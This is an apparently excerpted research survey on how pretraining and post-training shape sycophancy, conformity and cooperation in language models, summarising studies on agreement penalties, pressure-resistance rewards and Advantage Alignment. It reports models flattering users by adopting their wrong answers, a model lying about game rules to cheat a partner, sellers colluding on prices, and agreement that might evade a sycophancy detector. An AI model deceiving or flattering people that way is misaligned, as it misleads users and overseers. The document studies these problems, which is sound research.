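Later training can suppress a habit the model learned earlier. Suppose a model sides with a wrong majority 60% of the time before preference training. If conforming answers receive 3β less reward than other answers, that rate falls to 7% under the reweighting formula, whether the habit came from web text or from demonstrations. Blank and colleagues almost eliminated capitulation in one model just by swapping the labels on its preference data.

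A habit created by post-training can also depend on what the model learned in pretraining. An assistant can learn to give in to a doctor's objection only if it already has a concept of a doctor, which it gets from pretraining. Changing the base model may therefore change a habit that appears only after post-training.

The source of a heuristic matters more for how much a change costs and how long it lasts. A change to a base model can carry over to every assistant built from it, but pretraining is expensive to repeat if the change fails. Post-training is cheaper to revise, but a later stage can reverse its effects, as happened with cooperation in the Nemotron-Cascade lineage.

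### Dissenters and summaries in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce conformity without training. Devil's Advocate adds a participant who gives a wrong answer that differs from the majority's. Question Distillation replaces the list of earlier participants' answers with one sentence stating that they all chose B. Devil's Advocate clearly reduced conformity in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed little to begin with. Question Distillation also reduced conformity substantially.

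The researchers then added a dissenting wrong answer to trivia questions on which the user had suggested another wrong answer.

| Llama 3 8B | Adopts the user's answer | With a dissenter | Answers correctly | With a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.2% | 41.4% | 36.8% | 57.8% |
| Assistant | 25.2% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 87.6% |

The same dissenter prompt multiplied the odds of adopting the user's answer by about 0.4 in both the base model, whose deference can't come from post-training, and the assistant trained from it.

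Adding a dissenter doesn't always reduce errors. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, Qwen2 72B made more errors when one participant disagreed with a wrong majority. Zhu and colleagues also used only wrong majorities and mistaken users, on questions with a known answer. A dissenter might also weaken the influence of a majority that is right, and someone writing a prompt usually doesn't know whether the majority in it is right.

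*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that an objection without content can help a model correct its mistakes if the model can reason before answering. A limit on reply length could therefore make the same model look more sycophantic.

### A penalty on agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops preference training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. They subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that endorses the user's mistake. As before, A is the average of exp(reward / β) over the old model's agreeing answers, and C is the average over the rest. The penalty multiplies A by exp(−λ / β). Agreement stays at its old rate when the result equals C, so

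λ = β × log(A / C)

If A is no larger than C, the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, every agreeing answer earned 1 point, while nine in ten corrections earned nothing and the tenth earned 5. With β = 10, A is 1.105 and C is 1.065, so a penalty of 0.37 points on each agreeing answer keeps agreement at 50%. With β = 1, agreement falls without a penalty.

All agreeing answers to a prompt receive the same penalty, so training still favors the better ones. Among models that agree no more often than the old one, the corrected model has the smallest KL divergence from the model that uncorrected training would produce.

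This correction removes only the amplification. If the SFT model endorses false beliefs half the time, the corrected model will too. Reducing the rate from 50% to 10% would require an additional penalty of 2.2β, because the odds have to fall by a factor of nine. A developer can use the preference stage to reduce a habit that came from an earlier stage, but has to choose a target rate below the model's starting rate.

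The method also requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and to detect which answers endorse it. Endorsement is often implicit, and a model under strong optimization could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when selecting the best of several answers.

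### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

A penalty on agreement doesn't teach a model when it should change its answer. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) defines two requirements. A model is independent of pressure if an authority's assertion doesn't change its answers when the evidence stays the same. It is responsive to evidence if its answers differ when the evidence supports opposite conclusions. A model that never changes its answer meets only the first requirement.

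For each of 800 questions, the researchers wrote two passages that supported opposite positions. They recorded the model's answer with each passage without pressure, then added an authority who asserted the first position with one of three levels of force. The hardest case was when the authority asserted the first position but the passage supported the second.

Training began with a round of SFT on the answers given without pressure, followed by reinforcement learning with a five-part reward. The reward is higher for answers that stay close to the unpressured answer, follow from the passage, agree with the passage when the authority opposes it, avoid vague agreement and, on factual subjects, remain correct. The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 8B with one part of the reward left out at a time. Lower is better in the first column of scores, and higher is better in the other two.

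| Reward | Drift under pressure | Faithfulness to the passage | Contrast between opposite passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 |
| Without pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 |
| Without faithfulness to the passage | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 |
| Without taking the passage's side | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 |

Each omission mainly harmed the matching behavior, which suggests that developers can train resistance to pressure and response to evidence separately. However, these scores come from the same kind of automatic comparison as the reward, so a test outside the training format is more convincing. In such a test, where the user suggests a wrong answer to a question, five models adopted that answer 16–17 percentage points less often after training. The rate for Llama 3.1 fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so it still adopted the wrong answer more than half the time.

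Under the strongest pressure, Llama 3.1's share of steady answers on factual questions fell from 95.3% to 80.9% after SFT, then rose to 97.1% after reinforcement learning. Training on good answers to calm prompts evidently did not teach the model to give the same answers under pressure.

The improvement carried over to only some kinds of social sycophancy. Emotional validation and indirect advice declined by 11–18 points, but moral judgments that favored the user and acceptance of the user's questionable premises did not decline. Because this training also rewards a model for following whichever passage it reads, it could make the model more vulnerable to false documents that look like evidence.

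### When firm models ignore good objections

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) write that methods for reducing sycophancy, including SFT on examples designed for the purpose, often overcorrect, so that models reject users' correct statements and stubbornly defend their own wrong answers. Their method instead rewards each reasoning step that reduces uncertainty about the correct answer.

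Current frontier models show a similar trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopt an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopt it from a source described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model was initially wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer less often (27% against 98%).

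Opus 5 gave in less often than Sonnet 5, so a test of sycophancy alone would favor it. But Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between weak and strong support, as measured by how much the odds of adoption rose when the trustworthy source replaced the user. The odds rose by a factor of about 14 in Sonnet 5 and only about 1.4 in Opus 5.

Opus 5 may hold its initial answers more firmly. To rule out such differences between models, the researchers also changed one model at a time. They used system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and, in open-weight models, also adjusted internal activity. As models adopted the user's answers less often, they also adopted the trustworthy source's answers less often. Across these interventions, the two declines had a correlation of 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open-weight models.

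An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B suggests that sycophancy and updating from reliable sources partly share a mechanism. The researchers identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers, about one in ten million, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and wordings, while scores on general tests hardly changed. But the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, including corrections of their own mistakes. A separate search for weights that support updating from reliable sources selected about a third of the same 1,000. By comparison, repeating the original search with different examples selected 70–85% of them, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete.

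This result complicates any attempt to remove deference during pretraining. Base models already treat statements in a prompt as evidence, and an assistant needs that ability to use a search result or accept a correction. Filtering harmful deference out of the pretraining data, even if that were possible, could also remove that ability.

A test should therefore count failures in both directions. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which each prompt combines user pressure toward one answer with information that supports another. Its results distinguish a model that keeps its answer regardless from one that follows the pressure and one that follows the information.

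### Losing the ability to take the other side

Training a model toward one kind of conduct can also make it hard to get the opposite conduct when a user asks for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one end of each of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable choices, one matching each end of a dimension.

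With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, as intended. But as training continued, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. The same happened with direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the decline was larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker. After the models stopped selecting the opposing side from a list, they could still argue for it in their own words for a while, but this ability also declined.

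In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested perspective. Training it only to match answers to perspectives restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved its new default behavior. A developer may therefore be able to change a model's default behavior without losing its ability to answer from other perspectives.

These experiments used deliberately one-sided training on values, so the losses may be smaller in ordinary post-training. But an assistant trained never to conform might similarly lose the ability to play participants in Asch's experiment convincingly when a researcher wants to simulate them.

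### Fine-tuning for payoffs and principles

In games, researchers can specify the desired behavior mathematically. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples they generated by solving economic games. They trained one version to maximize its own payoff and another to also consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did, an idea from Kant's ethics.

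In a common form of this moral utility function, the player gives weight 1 − κ to its actual payoff and κ to the payoff it would receive if the partner made the same choice. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, defecting against a cooperator is worth

5(1 − κ) + 1κ = 5 − 4κ

Cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and is the better choice when κ exceeds one half. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when κ exceeds one third. A player with κ above one half is therefore principled but doesn't retaliate, since it cooperates in a single game whatever the partner does.

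Both fine-tuned models were more consistent than the original GPT-4o, which often cooperated too much and responded little to incentives. Fine-tuning also changed behavior in a market game in which two sellers repeatedly set prices. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the original model charged almost as much as a monopolist, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged least, though still more than the competitive price. When the prompt emphasized competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it. More cooperation isn't always an improvement, because cooperation between sellers comes at their customers' expense.

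### Learning to reciprocate

Reinforcement learning can erase a model's habit of cooperating. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had models from several families play copies of themselves and rewarded each player for its own points. In all three games tested, the models learned to play greedily and earned as little as players who never cooperate.

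Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how training scores each move. An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than the average alternative. Ordinary training reinforces moves that have a positive advantage for the player. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, which in simplified form gives

score = own advantage + w × (own past advantages) × (partner's advantage)

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the player and 3 for the partner, and w = 0.5. If the player's past advantages add up to 2, cooperation scores −1 + (0.5 × 2 × 3) = 2, and training reinforces it. If they add up to −2, cooperation scores −1 + (0.5 × −2 × 3) = −4, and training discourages it. The player learns to help a partner after doing well and to withhold help after doing badly, without anyone specifying tit-for-tat.

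The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in this way with eight random seeds. One game, Trust-and-Split, gives each player a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much coins are worth to them. The players exchange messages, then propose how many coins to take. The table shows the average points per round for the player named in each row.

| Player | Partner always trained to cooperate | Greedy partner | Advantage Alignment partner |
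|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to cooperate | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Greedy | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Greedy play earns slightly more than cooperation against a partner that always cooperates, but much less than either alternative against an Advantage Alignment partner. Retaliation is useful here because it makes cooperation the better choice for others. A new model trained to maximize its own points learned to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment player, but learned to cheat against GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by lying about which hand beats which.

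The trained players took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, and two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play. When the researchers applied the same settings to OLMo 3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Prompting for tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma without any training, but it did not produce robust cooperation in the two more complicated games.

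### Changing the pretraining text

Two experiments altered pretraining and then gave every model the same post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in situations involving deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and similar problems.

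Without the synthetic documents, the base model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced this to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. Removing most discussion of AI helped less than adding the good examples, reducing the rate to 31%. On questions that none of the synthetic documents covered, the good examples still reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%.

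The benefit persisted after post-training. After SFT and DPO, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model pretrained on good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unaltered model. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on bad examples also ended up less harmful after post-training than the unaltered one. A tendency strengthened in pretraining does not have to persist, and may even be easier to correct in post-training.

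Adding good examples only in the last 1% of base training was almost as effective as adding them throughout pretraining. After post-training, and without the special prompt, models chose harmful actions 15.2% of the time with late examples and 13.2% of the time with examples throughout. Models with good examples scored 2–4 percentage points lower on average across seven ability tests than models without them. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, which was too expensive for the researchers to repeat with other seeds.

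In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a greater advantage in starting early. They added short first-person reflections, written according to a set of moral principles, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Some models were trained on the reflections from the start and others only near the end. Models that started early ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas and chose risky actions less often, while starting late produced neither change. Late reflections still improved resistance to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

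On the risk test, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in one with 3 billion, which was also trained on five times as much text. But the benefits shrank when the SFT data did not express the same character as the reflections, so post-training still had to connect the behavior learned in pretraining to the assistant.

These two experiments show that the effects of changing pretraining text can persist through post-training, but neither measured conformity, default acceptance or repeated cooperation. The added documents described how an AI should behave, which teaches behavior more directly than changing how often people in ordinary text follow a majority.

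### Which behavior to aim for

Researchers who want to simulate people have good reason to preserve human-like heuristics, including the mistakes they cause. A model that never conforms can't stand in for participants who conform in a third of trials. Human heuristics can also work well with little information. For example, copying the majority works when most people in a group know the answer. But an assistant that repeated a false medical claim because several others had made it would give bad advice, even if people often make the same mistake.

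Maximizing payoffs suits an agent that bargains or trades for a client. Lu and colleagues argue that a developer should choose an explicit utility function before deploying such an agent, so that others can check whether its choices respond properly to incentives. Deciding whose payoffs count, and over what period, is difficult. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, greedy training left all players poorer. Two sellers who colluded successfully would get richer but harm everyone who buys from them.

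A third view is that the right response depends on the situation. For factual claims, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad use Bayesian updating as an ideal. Suppose a model gives its own answer an 80% chance of being right and the only alternative 20%. If a source that is right 90% of the time supports the alternative, the odds for the model's answer fall from 4 to 4/9, a probability of 31%, and the model should switch. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the probability falls to 73%, and the model should keep its answer. A user who repeats the claim adds almost no evidence, because a mistaken user can insist as easily as a correct one.

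This is the best of the three standards for an assistant answering factual questions. An assistant that weighs evidence by default could still simulate a conformist on request, if post-training preserves its ability to take other perspectives. In games, the corresponding standard would be to cooperate with partners who cooperate, guard against those who don't, and resume cooperation when they do.

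It is hard to decide which social cues a model should ignore when those cues carry information. Mohsin and colleagues count "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure, which a model should ignore. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad count an expert's endorsement as a reason to update. A model trained to the first standard could therefore appear to update too little when tested by the second. Defaults raise the same problem. A preselected pension plan may reflect expert advice, but an online shop may preselect an insurance policy only because it profits from the sale.
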